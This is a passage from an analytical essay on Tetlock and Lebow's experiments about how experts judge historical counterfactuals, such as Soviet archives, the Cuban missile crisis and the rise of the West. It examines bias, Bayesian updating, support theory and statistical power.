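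In the next three studies, Tetlock asked experts to imagine that researchers had made a discovery in the archives that bore on one of these counterfactuals, and he randomly varied what it showed. For example, one counterfactual claims that the party could have replaced Stalin with someone milder. In one version, the documents might show that senior officials had seriously considered removing him and relaxing his policies. In the other, equally plausible documents would show that no such group existed. Both versions describe the researchers' methods in the same way, and the experts then say how much they trust the research.

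A skeptic could question any find in the Soviet archives on several grounds. The papers could be forgeries, or the researchers could have picked only the ones that suited their argument. The officials who wrote the documents might have lied to each other to protect themselves under Stalin. The researchers might also have political motives. These doubts apply equally whichever way the result comes out, so an expert who raises them about one version of the find should be ready to raise them about the other.

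Tetlock found that experts judged research more harshly when its result contradicted their view of Soviet history than when it supported that view. This let them dismiss discoveries they didn't like and stay confident in what they already believed. His experts generally relied on their preconceptions, but those who valued simple explanations and closure did so more.

Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than the surveys. Suppose a historian has spent ten years in Moscow archives and knows that a certain collection is full of forgeries. In a survey, that experience could explain both her conservatism and her distrust of a liberal-sounding document. In the experiment, she is randomly assigned to read either that the documents support her view or that they contradict it. With enough participants, the two groups will on average be equally conservative, experienced and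 suspicious of Moscow archives. If the experts who read the unwelcome result still think less of the research, the result itself must be the reason.

The experiment doesn't randomize ideology. Conservatives and liberals also differ in what they have read, where they trained and whom they trust, and any of these might explain why a result is unwelcome to one person and pleasing to another. So although the studies show that an unwelcome result makes experts judge the method more harshly, they don't show that ideology, rather than something that goes along with it, makes the result unwelcome.

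Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had done a similar experiment with students in 1979, in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They picked 24 students who favored the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and had each read about two studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighboring states with and without the penalty. For half of the students, the before-and-after study supported deterrence and the other study contradicted it. For the other half, the researchers swapped the results. The students found whichever study agreed with them more convincing, and criticized the method of the other. By the end, they said their original opinions had become stronger. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who have spent a career on a subject still react this way.

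His result may not fully carry over to real archives, for two reasons. The experts knew that nobody had found anything, so they could be dismissive without consequence. A historian who dismisses a major real find has to do so in print, in front of colleagues who can read the same papers. When Russia released documents in the 1990s showing that Stalin had approved the North Korean invasion of the South in 1950, historians who had played down his role had to deal with them. On the other hand, someone with a reputation at stake also has more to lose by admitting a mistake than an anonymous participant has. The hypothetical version could therefore overstate or understate the problem.

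A difference between two groups also doesn't show which one is in error. The experts who disliked the result may have been too harsh, or they may have asked the right questions while the experts who liked it were too easily pleased. A third group that rated the method before hearing any result would help to distinguish these possibilities. If its ratings matched those of the experts who liked the result, then the unwelcome result was making people harsher.

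### When a surprising result deserves more scrutiny

One objection is that experts should be harder on results that contradict what they have good reason to believe. We reasonably judge the same instrument differently depending on its reading. If a kitchen thermometer shows that the oven is at 180 degrees, we believe it, but if the same thermometer shows minus 40, we replace it.

Documents found in archives can also be wrong. In 1993 an American researcher reported finding, in the Communist Party archives in Moscow, a Russian translation of a 1972 report by a North Vietnamese general. According to the report, Hanoi was holding 1,205 American prisoners, about twice as many as it later released. Skeptics pointed out, among other problems, that the general did not hold the post the document gave him. The document could be a genuine Soviet file and still be inaccurate. People who already knew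 a lot about the prisoners had reason to look for such mistakes, and it would have been foolish to ask them to forget what they knew.

The Bayesian version of this argument can be made exact. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the party could not have replaced Stalin with a milder leader. Before she hears about the archive team's result, she thinks there is an 80% chance that its research is sound. To keep things simple, say that sound research always gets the right answer, while unsound research is a coin toss. If the team reports that no milder alternative existed, the probability that its research is sound becomes

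(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.82 ≈ 88%

If the team reports that there was a milder alternative, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 44%

So a completely unbiased expert can rate the same research at 88% or 44% depending on what it finds. A survey of such experts would look much like Tetlock's result, which means that unequal ratings alone can't prove that an expert is biased.

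But the same calculation also shows how much she should revise her view of Stalin. The unwelcome report could come from sound research, in which case she was wrong (a weight of 0.08), from unsound research that gave the wrong answer by chance (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09), or from unsound research that happened to be right (0.01). Her old view is correct only in the second case, so her confidence in it should fall from 90% to 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. She can justifiably think much less of the research only if she also becomes much less sure about Stalin. After the welcome report, her confidence should rise from 90% to just under 99%.

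Beforehand, she expects the welcome report with probability 82% and the unwelcome one with probability 18%, so the likely small gain in confidence and the unlikely large loss cancel out. They must, because if she could predict which way the evidence would move her on average, she should have moved already. If a welcome discovery would make her more confident but an unwelcome one would not make her less confident, she is applying a double standard by letting the archive count only in her favor, however good her objections to the documents are.

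One way to tell prudence from prejudice is to measure the expert's belief in the historical claim before and after seeing the evidence, as well as the expert's rating of the method. Tetlock reports that experts kept their confidence in their earlier assessments, which is evidence against prudence but doesn't settle the matter for any particular expert. Someone who began by thinking that the research was very likely to be worthless, or who was 99.9% sure about Stalin, would be right to change their belief very little.

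In the Bayesian calculation, the surprising result is evidence of some hidden flaw, such as a forgery that the team failed to notice, but it is not evidence about things the expert can see for herself. If the description says that the team read every tenth file in the collection, the result can't change whether that was a good way to sample the files. Bayesian reasoning therefore doesn't justify an expert who calls the sampling sensible when the result supports her view and careless when it doesn't.

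Experimenters could vary the method as well as the result. Some experts would read about a team that had checked its documents against independent copies, and others about a team that had checked nothing. Careful experts should care about this difference whatever the result, though less when the result is what they expected, while experts who use method as an excuse will notice the missing checks mostly when they want to reject the result.

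A finding can also be surprising without being unwelcome. A liberal who had sadly concluded that no milder communism was ever possible would be surprised and pleased to read that Stalin had nearly fallen. If she checks that report as carefully as a conservative would, surprise explains her scrutiny. If she accepts it with less scrutiny, her judgment depends partly on what she wants to be true.

Even justified scrutiny can distort a field over time. Historians have limited time, so it makes sense for them to check the claims that look wrong. But then they will catch most of the errors in surprising work and miss those in unsurprising work. Someone who later counts the studies that have not been refuted will find that they favor the accepted view, partly because nobody checked the ones that support it. The remedy is to give an unchecked study less weight than a checked one, even when its result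 seems obviously right.

### Asking for the numbers in advance

Tetlock's later work tested the Bayesian defense directly. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how experts in the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. The project ran for almost twenty years, so the researchers could see how the forecasts turned out. For some questions, they also asked how likely an outcome would be if the expert's own view of the situation were right, and how likely if the most plausible rival view were right. Bayes' rule combines these numbers with the expert's initial confidence to give the confidence the expert ought to have once the outcome is known. This standard comes from the expert's own answers, so it doesn't depend on the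 researchers' opinions.

Suppose an expert in 1988 is 70% confident in his view that the Soviet Communist Party is strong. He says that it has an 80% chance of surviving to 1993 if he is right, and a 30% chance if his rivals are. The party falls. His own view gave that a 20% chance and the rival view gave it 70%, so his confidence should now be

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%

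He should lower his estimate by 30 points. Tetlock found that when a result surprised experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively, they moved their estimates about 59% as far as they should have by their own numbers. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, moved theirs about 19% as far, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In this example, the average fox would end at about 52% and the average hedgehog at about 64%.

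The "almost right" defense can be included in this calculation. After watching the coup, the expert might decide that he had underestimated the role of luck, and that even a strong party had a 40% chance of falling. If he leaves the rival's estimate unchanged, his confidence should fall from 70% to 57% instead of to 40%. The defense thus reduces the drop from 30 points to 13. To justify no drop at all, he would have to say that the party was as likely to fall on his view as on his rival's. In that case the forecast never tested his theory, and he could not have claimed a success if the party had survived.

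If experts record their estimates before an event, others can check afterwards whether they changed their views as much as those estimates required. Without that record, an expert can sincerely adjust the estimates after the event until they no longer require a change of view. Specialists can also agree in advance on which findings would count against their views, as researchers later asked people on opposite sides of the dispute over AI risk to do.

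Historians can make predictions about events that are already over, because a great deal of what happened is still unknown to them. In *Predicting The Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) call for explicit, testable predictions of this kind, including tournaments in which people compete at retrodiction, which means saying what they expect to be true of past events before they see the evidence. Governments often release their diplomatic files after twenty or thirty years. Before an archive opens, a historian could write down what she expects a cabinet's papers to show, how much she would trust them, and how far each possible answer would change her mind.

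## Giving experts detailed what-if chains: the first Cuban missile crisis experiment

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) varied what 76 experts thought about just before judging the Cuban missile crisis. They randomly assigned the experts, who were 26% of those they approached, to three groups. A control group of 30 read no scenarios. A second group of 23 read three close-call scenarios in which the crisis turned violent. The remaining 23 read the same three scenarios plus nine supporting what-ifs, three for each scenario.

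The what-if chains were meant to counter hindsight bias by reminding experts how uncertain the outcome once looked. Lebow describes this as using one bias to reduce another, since people also tend to overestimate the likelihood of whatever they have just pictured. He cites a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, in which people who read scenarios about the later lives of therapy patients judged those outcomes more likely than people who had not. The effect persisted even when participants knew the scenarios were hypothetical.

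### How a supporting what-if works

The supporting what-ifs made the antecedent of a scenario easier to believe. For example, a scenario might have Kennedy ordering a reprisal for the downing of an American plane (the antecedent), which leads to a wider war (the consequence). In the actual crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed a few days earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the anti-aircraft site responsible, but Kennedy held back.

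A chain like those in the experiment might support this antecedent with three what-if questions. Gunners in Cuba also fired on low-flying American planes that day, so what if they had shot one down, and Kennedy had lost two pilots in an afternoon? What if Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of the previous day had not reached Kennedy? And what if the Air Force had followed the agreed plan before the White House told it to wait?

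All three make the reprisal more believable, but none is evidence about whether the Soviets would have hit back. An expert who thinks Moscow would have tolerated the loss of one anti-aircraft site can accept all three without much changing her estimate of how likely war was.

For an expert who does expect Soviet retaliation, the list can be a good reason to raise that estimate. Suppose she had thought only about the crisis as it happened, with one plane lost, and put the chance of a reprisal at 15%. The list makes her consider the loss of a second plane. She decides that this had a 20% chance of happening and would have raised the chance of a reprisal to 60%. Her overall probability of a reprisal should now be

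0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%

If she thinks a reprisal had a 50% chance of starting a war, her probability of war by this route rises from 7.5% to 12%. The story in which the gunners hit a second plane, Kennedy retaliates and war follows has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%. She would commit the conjunction fallacy if she thought this story more probable than a reprisal leading to war in general.

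The experiment couldn't detect that mistake because the curves measured the probabilities the experts gave to peace and to all violent outcomes combined. Experts who rated violence as more probable after reading the chains might have made a mistake, or they might have remembered something relevant.

### Drawing the curves

The experts gave their probabilities by drawing two curves on a graph that covered the crisis from 16 October, when Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 29 October, by which time it had ended. The inevitability curve showed when they thought some form of peaceful resolution had become inevitable. The researchers fixed the probability of peace at 1 on 29 October, and the experts worked backward from there, a day at a time. An expert who thought the superpowers had never come close to fighting could draw a nearly flat line along the top, while another might draw a dip on 24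 October, when Soviet ships were approaching the blockade, and a deeper one on the day of the U-2 incident.

For the impossibility curve, experts judged when all the more violent outcomes had become impossible. This curve peaks on dangerous days and ends at 0 on 29 October. If an expert's answers are consistent, each curve is the other turned upside down.

A curve shows how an expert thinks the risk of war changed during the crisis, which a single rating can't. Two historians might both call the crisis "fairly dangerous", one because he thinks war was a steady risk for two weeks and the other because he thinks it was very close for one afternoon. The first view suggests that the problem was the confrontation itself, while the second points to a particular accident or decision. But nobody remembers the crisis as fourteen separate probabilities, so experts presumably made up many of the points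 as they drew.

### When peace and war add up to more than one

Some experts drew the peace curve first and others the violence curve. Each expert's probabilities of peace and war added up to 1.04 on average, close to the correct total of 1. The total was 1.19 when the average probability of peace came from the experts who began with peace and the average probability of war came from those who began with war. It was 0.90 when both averages came from the experts who answered that question second.

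Made-up percentages that produce these totals show how they fit together:

| | Peace | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who drew peace first | 70% | 34% | 104% |
| Experts who drew war first | 56% | 49% | 105% |

Adding across a row gives a total close to 100%. The two groups' first answers, 70% and 49%, add up to 119%, and their second answers, 34% and 56%, add up to 90%. With groups of equal size, the average total per person must be midway between those two sums. The 1.04 therefore reflects an excess in the first answers mostly canceled out by a shortfall in the second, and isn't separate evidence that experts are nearly coherent.

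The first answers are the informative ones because the experts have no earlier figure to match. An expert who has just put the probability of peace at 70% can subtract to get about 30% for war, without thinking about ships or spy planes. An expert who starts with war has to judge it directly, so her answer shows how probable war seems to her when she thinks about it. Comparing her group's first answers with those of the group that started with peace reveals a conflict that neither group had the chance to correct.

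The second answers suggest that the experts partly adjusted them to fit their first answers. If the experts had subtracted their first answers from 1, the second answers would have totaled 2 − 1.19, or 0.81. If they had ignored their first answers, the second answers would presumably have totaled 1.19. The actual total, 0.90, is about three-quarters of the way from 1.19 to 0.81.

Overlap between the two questions could explain the total of 1.19, but not the 0.90. If the United States had bombed a single site and the Soviets had then agreed to a settlement, an expert might reasonably count that both as "some form of peaceful resolution" and as a "more violent" outcome than the real one. Her two probabilities could then add up to more than 1 without being inconsistent. But overlap alone would push the total above 1 whichever question came first.

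The simplest version of support theory doesn't predict the total of 1.19 either, since its probabilities for two rival descriptions always add up to 1. The theory can accommodate the result if the question changes what the experts compare. Those who start with peace would compare it with a vague "anything else", and those who start with violent outcomes would compare them with an equally vague remainder. The side described in the question would then have the advantage of a fuller description.

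Lebow takes the difference between the two curves as support for W. V. Quine's claim that no language for describing data is neutral between theories, and for the constructivist view that how we pose an apparently factual question shapes the answer we find. The second claim is true of these experts, whose answers did depend on the wording. But if the questions are strictly complementary, as Lebow says, probabilities that add up to 1.19 can't both be right, so it would be a mistake to treat the two sets of answers as equally good ways of seeing the crisis.

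### Three scenarios against three scenarios with support

The two scenario groups did not differ in the probabilities they gave to peace and war, so the extra detail in the nine supporting what-ifs had no measured effect beyond that of the first three scenarios. If more detail made an alternative seem more probable, the experts who read the what-ifs would have seen the most contingency, giving peace the lowest probability and war the highest.

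This contradicts an earlier description of the same experiment. In a July 2000 article citing a manuscript from that April, Lebow said that judgments of contingency varied "in proportion" to the amount of unpacking. The manuscript may have used an earlier analysis, or Lebow may have been describing a general trend across the three groups. Either way, the published comparison doesn't support a proportional effect, so the 2000 article overstates the result.

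Tetlock and Lebow blame fatigue. The third group had twelve items, and busy people may have skimmed the last few. This is plausible, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed, and other explanations fit just as well. Three scenarios may be enough to remind a specialist that the crisis was dangerous, so that nine more prompts add little. Or experts may have found some of the supporting what-ifs weak, and a weak argument can make a reader trust a scenario less than no argument would. Researchers could test for fatigue by giving the long version to half of a group in one sitting and to the other half over several days.

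Fatigue could hide an effect of the supporting what-ifs by making people read carelessly, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the two curves in the same way. Careless reading wouldn't by itself make people favor whichever outcome they judged first. Lebow points out that tired or bored people would give more random answers, whereas the answers to the two questions differed systematically.

The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 23 people in each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the extra detail shifted judgments by half a standard deviation, which many psychologists would call a medium effect, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effect would have to be over 0.8 standard deviations. A very large effect of the nine what-ifs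 is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect that was still useful.

Tetlock and Lebow nevertheless warn, in summarizing all their experiments, that the more effort experts put into exploring counterfactual worlds, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many scenarios. This experiment doesn't support the claim that the risk grows with effort, because it compared two amounts of detail and found no difference.

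### Any scenarios against none

The two scenario groups did not differ, so the researchers merged them and compared these 46 experts with the 30 who had read no scenarios. This time the scenarios did have an effect, mainly on experts with a low need for closure, who are comfortable with ambiguity. These experts saw the outcome as more contingent after reading the scenarios, while the judgments of those who prefer definite answers hardly changed.

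This fits the surveys, in which believers with a high need for closure were the most resistant to close calls. Unlike the surveys, the experiment used random assignment, so the scenarios can explain the difference. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that counterfactual reasoning is not wholly driven by theory, and that many experts can surprise themselves when encouraged to work through a what-if.

The merging weakens this result somewhat, because the researchers decided on it after seeing the data. Comparing "some scenarios" with "none" is reasonable, and a skeptic might well have proposed it in advance. But researchers who can choose between three separate groups, a trend and a merged group have several chances to find an effect, and an ordinary significance test accounts for only one. Merging can also produce an average that fits neither of the original groups. If three scenarios had lowered the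 probability of peace by ten points and the longer version had lowered it by two, the merged effect would be six points, and the difference between two groups of 23 might well go undetected.

The finding about need for closure is even less certain, because it compares two effects. If half of the experts in each group were high in need for closure and half were low, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error twice that of the overall effect, or nearly half a standard deviation. Real differences of that size between kinds of people are uncommon. The finding is more believable because it agrees with the surveys, but it needs to be tested in a larger sample.

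Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if the same sorts of people finish in each one. The short version drew 30 replies and the other two drew 23 each, so if the researchers sent out equal numbers, the short version had a somewhat higher response rate. People who enjoy what-ifs are probably the most likely to finish a long list of them, and they may have seen more contingency in the crisis to begin with. This is only a possibility, since a gap of seven replies could easily be due to chance, but only 26% of the experts replied, so those who did could differ considerably between groups.

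A mistake in the materials could have affected the curves too. One item, as printed, gives the wrong date for the shooting down of the U-2, which matters because the experts had to judge how dangerous each day was. An expert who trusted the item could have put a dip in the wrong place, and one who noticed the error might have taken the other scenarios less seriously. The control group never saw the item. The error should have little effect on an expert's average over the whole crisis, but it makes comparisons of particular days less reliable.

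The most serious doubt is whether the scenarios changed what the experts believed or only what they said. Two researchers had written several ways in which the crisis could have ended in war. An expert might take this as a hint that war was a real possibility and, out of politeness, draw a slightly lower curve for peace. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because only the people who read the scenarios got the hint. Politeness could even explain the need-for-closure result, if people who tolerate ambiguity are also more willing to go along with someone else's suggestion.

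Ross found that scenarios have an effect even when readers know they are hypothetical, but a reader who knows that a story is invented can still guess what its author hopes to hear. A better control group would have read equally long scenarios in which the crisis ended peacefully even sooner. If those raised experts' estimates of the probability of peace as much as the violent ones lowered them, experts would be responding to whatever they had read, though perhaps still out of politeness. This objection applies less to the later experiments, in which the experts supplied the content themselves instead of reading a researcher's story.

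## Splitting the alternatives into parts: the missile crisis again and the rise of the West

In the second and third experiments of their 2001 article, Tetlock and Lebow asked some of the experts to divide the outcomes that never happened into smaller and smaller groups, and to judge how probable each had been. They gave none of the experts stories to read.

The second experiment went back to the Cuban missile crisis, with 64 experts. A control group of 30 judged the "more violent endings" of the crisis as a single class. The other 34 split the class in three stages. They first separated fighting that stayed local from fighting that spread beyond the Caribbean, then divided each of these by whether it caused fewer or more than 100 casualties. Finally, they divided the deadlier outcomes by whether the two sides kept to conventional weapons or used nuclear ones. This produced six kinds of violent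 ending:

- local fighting with fewer than 100 casualties
- local fighting with more than 100 casualties and only conventional weapons
- local fighting with more than 100 casualties and nuclear weapons
- wider fighting with fewer than 100 casualties
- wider fighting with more than 100 casualties and only conventional weapons
- wider fighting with more than 100 casualties and nuclear weapons

Every violent ending belongs to exactly one of the six parts. An expert's probabilities for the six parts should therefore add up to her probability of violence, and that total plus her probability of peace should equal 1.

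In the third experiment, on the rise of the West, 63 world historians judged, for the period from 1000 to 1850, how probable it was that the West would come to dominate the world in some form, and how probable the alternatives were. A control group of 27 treated the alternatives as one class, and the other 36 split them up. In a world without Western dominance, China or the Islamic world might have dominated instead, or no region might have, and each of these outcomes could have come about in several ways.

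This question is much vaguer than the one about 1962. Tetlock, Lebow and Parker (2006), in *Unmaking the West*, a collection of essays on how the West might have failed to rise, note that scholars have offered at least a dozen definitions of "the West". For most of the period they define it as a compact part of Europe stretching from Naples to Glasgow and east to Wroclaw. A historian who thinks of the West as a set of ideas that any society could have adopted may give quite different dates. But vagueness alone can't explain a total above 1. Whatever she means by the West, it either came to dominate or it didn't, so if she means the same thing in both questions, her two answers should add up to 1.

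### How far the totals rose

The probabilities experts gave to what actually happened and to everything else should add up to 1. The table shows that they did not, and that the sums were far from 1 after unpacking.

| | Low need for closure | High need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, violent endings judged together | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Missile crisis, violent endings split | 1.38 | 1.18 |
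| Rise of the West, alternatives judged together | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Rise of the West, alternatives split | 1.41 | 1.21 |

For the missile crisis, unpacking raised the total by 0.26 among experts with a low need for closure and by 0.14 among those with a high need. For the rise of the West, the increases were 0.32 and 0.18, respectively.

The error on each part can be small. Divided among six kinds of violence, 0.26 is a little over four percentage points each, or about four millimeters on a graph ten centimeters tall. An expert who believes that a local war with nuclear weapons had one chance in a thousand would have to draw its line a tenth of a millimeter above the axis. A line high enough to see would put the chance at about 1%.

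Experts who like definite answers did better here than in the surveys, where they were the quickest to reject threatening close calls. Unpacking raised their totals only a little more than half as much as it raised other experts' totals. With perhaps 17 or 18 people of each kind in an unpacking group, a single experiment would be weak evidence. But the gap between the two kinds of expert after unpacking was 0.20 in both experiments, despite their very different topics, which makes the difference easier to believe.

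The totals may, however, make the experts with a high need for closure look more consistent than they are. Suppose that in the missile crisis control group, these experts put peace at 90% and violence at 14%, while those with a low need put peace at 80% and violence at 32%. These made-up figures give the reported totals of 1.04 and 1.12. If unpacking then raises only the violence estimates, until the totals reach the reported 1.18 and 1.38, violence doubles from 14% to 28% in the high-need group and rises by about 80%, from 32% to 58%, in the low-need group. So unpacking may have had just as strong a proportional effect on the high-need experts. Their total would then have risen less because they gave the alternatives very little probability to begin with.

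Judgments can also be consistent without being accurate. Someone who puts the chance of peace at 99% and war at 1% has estimates that add up to 100%, but may be badly wrong about 1962.

### Inevitable in 1731, avoidable until 1749

The historians also contradicted themselves about dates. Western dominance becomes inevitable when every alternative becomes impossible, so the two dates should be the same. On average, however, the control group thought that Western dominance became inevitable in 1731 but that alternatives remained possible until 1749, an overlap of eighteen years. After unpacking, the dates were 1751 and 1787, and the overlap doubled to thirty-six years.

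In 1757 the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey, which gave it control of Bengal. A historian who held the unpacking group's average view would have to say that Western dominance was already certain before the battle and could still have failed thirty years after it.

The thirty-six-year gap can understate the contradiction, because the dates show only where one curve reaches certainty and the other reaches zero. The curves can end close together and still differ widely in the centuries before that. The gap is only about 4% of the period the historians were judging, so it makes the contradiction look milder than the total of 1.41 does.

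Both dates also moved later, the date for the alternatives by 38 years and the date for Western dominance by 20. The second shift is more interesting because the historians split only the alternatives. If thinking about China and the Islamic world made Western dominance itself look less settled, then unpacking did more than inflate a sum. But 20 years is weak evidence for this, because historians' dates could easily differ by a century or more. If their standard deviation was 100 years, the difference between groups of 27 and 36 people has a standard error of about 25 years, so a shift of 20 could be chance.

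### Did unpacking free the experts from their theories?

In the control groups, experts' judgments followed their theories closely, much as in the surveys. The correlation was 0.61 for the missile crisis and 0.63 for the rise of the West, but only 0.27 and 0.25 among experts who had unpacked the alternatives. Theory thus accounted for 37% and 40% of the variation in the control groups, and for 7% and 6% among those who had unpacked. Thinking about particular outcomes appears to make experts rely less on general rules.

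That would matter in the argument over the West, where theory and politics are hard to separate. Tetlock and colleagues write that historians on the right tend to think Western dominance was likely for centuries, while those on the left tend to call it a fluke. When conservatives do accept a what-if, they prefer one in which deeper forces soon return history to its original course. The editors cite the 2001 article for this, but its support is somewhat limited because the surveys' scales captured ideology only indirectly. They also mention Richard Evans, who sees the opposite pattern and thinks right-wing historians love what-ifs, particularly those in which the British Empire survives. Both observations could be correct if people on each side enjoy imagining away the outcomes they regret. A method that made such people look at the outcomes themselves would be useful.

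The difference between the two correlations is not good evidence that theory stopped mattering. One is clearly different from zero and the other is not, but the question is whether they differ from each other. By the usual 95% margin, the correlation of 0.61 in a group of 30 is consistent with a true value anywhere between about 0.32 and 0.80, and the correlation of 0.27 in a group of 34 with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.56. These ranges overlap quite a lot.

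The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a test for this comparison. Correlations cannot go above 1, which makes their sampling error lopsided, so the test first converts each correlation *r* into a number whose error is nearly symmetrical:

f(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

It then divides the difference between the two converted values by its standard error, which depends only on the sizes of the groups:

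z = (f(r₁) − f(r₂)) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

For the missile crisis, with 30 controls and 34 experts who unpacked, this gives

z = (0.709 − 0.277) / √(1/27 + 1/31) = 0.432 / 0.263 ≈ 1.64

For the rise of the West, with 27 and 36, it gives

z = (0.741 − 0.255) / √(1/24 + 1/33) = 0.486 / 0.268 ≈ 1.81

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so neither drop is significant alone. If unpacking had no effect on the link with theory, differences at least this large would turn up about 10% and 7% of the time. But both experiments point the same way, and it is reasonable to pool them. Adding the two values and dividing by the square root of 2 gives

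z = (1.64 + 1.81) / √2 ≈ 2.4

Chance would produce a combined result that large only about 1.5% of the time. So the link with theory probably did weaken, but this conclusion depends on both experiments, and the size of the change is very uncertain.

A weaker correlation could also come from noisier answers. An expert who unpacks makes six small judgments where a control makes one, and each has its own error. If believers and doubters in deterrence still differ by as much on average, but their answers scatter more widely around those averages, the correlation falls even though no one relies any less on theory. For noise alone to lower it from 0.61 to 0.27, the spread of the experts' answers would have to grow by a factor of 0.61/0.27, or about 2.3. That increase is large enough that noise probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could easily be part of it. Comparing the average answers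 of believers and doubters before and after unpacking would help show whether experts relied less on theory, because random scatter has no systematic effect on the gap between those averages.

A weaker link with theory is also not an improvement in itself. Historians who answered at random would not be influenced by their theories, but their judgments would be no better for it. If deterrence does make leaders cautious, an expert who forgets this while picturing a naval battle is neglecting useful knowledge.

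### A change of mind or an adding-up error

The totals only partly show whether the experts who unpacked came to believe that war had been more likely, or simply made six small overestimates that someone else added together. For low-closure experts on the missile crisis, the total probability of peace and violence rose from 1.12 in the control group to 1.38 in the unpacking group. That rise equals the increase in the probability of violence minus any fall in the probability of peace. If the probability of peace stayed the same, the probability of violence rose by 26 points. If peace fell by ten points, violence rose by 36. In both cases, 26 points of the increase in violence are not offset by a fall in the probability of peace.

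If the experts had fully changed their minds, they would have lowered their estimates of peace by as much as they raised their estimates of violence, and their total would have stayed close to the control group's. Instead, they accepted more ways the crisis could have ended badly but still thought a good ending nearly as likely as before. So at least a large part of the effect does not reflect a complete change of mind about the crisis.

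Support theory predicts this even if experts learn nothing new, because an expert who judges each kind of war separately gives each one somewhat more than its share of the probability. If someone then asked her for the probability of violence as a whole, she might well give the figure she would have given at the start.

Splitting the alternatives may nevertheless have reminded some experts of something important. The Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads, which they could have used against an invasion fleet or the American base at Guantánamo. These are easy to overlook because most people picture nuclear war in 1962 as an exchange of long-range missiles. The Kennedy administration didn't know about the warheads, and Robert McNamara, its secretary of defense, learned of them only in 1992. A specialist might forget them when thinking about "violent endings" in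 general, but she probably won't when she has to estimate the probability of local fighting with nuclear weapons. She should then raise her probability of violence, provided that she also lowers her probability of peace.

Two additions to the design would separate these possibilities. After judging the six parts, the experts could give one overall probability of violence. If it matched the control group's figure, splitting violence into parts had inflated the sum without changing the experts' overall judgment. If it matched the sum of the parts, they had come to believe the higher figure. Researchers could also show the experts their totals and ask them to revise their estimates to add up to 100%. An expert who cuts the six kinds of war back to a total of 20% has decided that imagining them led her to overestimate them, while one who cuts peace from 80% to 50% has decided that she had underestimated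 the risk of war.

The number of parts could also vary. If each part adds its own small overestimate, twelve kinds of war should produce a higher total than six, and twenty-four a higher total still. If unpacking instead works by reminding people of dangers they had overlooked, the total should level off once the list covers the main ones.

Both experiments also split only the outcomes that didn't happen. The missile crisis could have ended peacefully in several ways. Khrushchev might have withdrawn the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, or for an open trade involving the American missiles in Turkey. The United Nations might have arranged a freeze, or Kennedy might have decided to live with the missiles. Support theory implies that experts who judged each of these possibilities separately would give peace a higher total than the controls did.

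Western dominance is also a large class of outcomes. As Tetlock and colleagues explain, a writer who wants to undo it has to remove every form it could have taken, because without the British Empire, power might only pass to another part of Western Europe or to North America. A historian who had to consider Spanish, Dutch, French and British versions might well decide that one or another was almost bound to succeed.

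The choice of categories might also influence experts directly, because the researchers drew up the ones for the missile crisis. An expert who sees a separate line for nuclear war outside the Caribbean may assume that somebody thinks it deserves a probability above zero.

### Correcting hindsight or inflating everything

Tetlock and Lebow offer two readings of their results. The first is that hindsight had made the control group's estimate for violence too low, and unpacking moved it closer to the right level. The second is that unpacking inflates the probability of whatever people unpack, so the experts would have assigned too much probability to too many alternatives even if they had started with no hindsight bias.

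The same expert can estimate too low because of hindsight and then too high because of unpacking. Suppose the right figure for violence, given everything historians know, is 30%. An expert influenced by hindsight says 15%, but after unpacking, her estimates for the parts add up to 45%. The exercise has replaced her original error with one of the same size in the opposite direction. Had the parts added up to 35%, she would have ended up much closer to the right figure, though her probabilities would still total 120% if she left peace at 85%. Nobody can look up the right figure for 1962, so forecasts whose outcomes become known are a better way to find out which error is larger.

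By 2006 the corrective reading had become the more prominent one. In the preface to their book, Tetlock and colleagues say experiments have shown that people who imagine counterfactual worlds more fully are more likely to "realize" that history could have gone differently. "Realize" implies that the new judgment is correct. The sentence also implies that the effect grows with the amount of detail, which the 2001 experiments did not show. Adding nine supporting what-ifs to three scenarios had no measurable further effect, and the unpacking experiments only compared experts who split the alternatives into parts with experts who did not.

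In the preface, the editors warn readers about a different kind of detail, the extra if-then links in a single argument. They point out that each link is another place for the argument to go wrong, and that people are notoriously insensitive to this when they follow a complex story. This warning gives readers good reason to distrust a long story in which a change at the Battle of Salamis in 480 BC prevents the Industrial Revolution. But it doesn't protect them from a list of twenty separate ways the West might have failed, each of them short and each given a slightly generous probability of 3%.

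The editors wanted the exercise to teach humility. They open with an imaginary book from a world in which China conquered Japan, colonized the Americas and became the dominant power. Its scholars discuss whether things could have gone otherwise and conclude that nothing would have stopped China, not even the Mongol armies turning back before conquering Europe. The joke works because the scholars' confidence is familiar. But although people in any world would think their own history inevitable, some histories are still more likely than others, and some outcomes are close to inevitable by a certain date.

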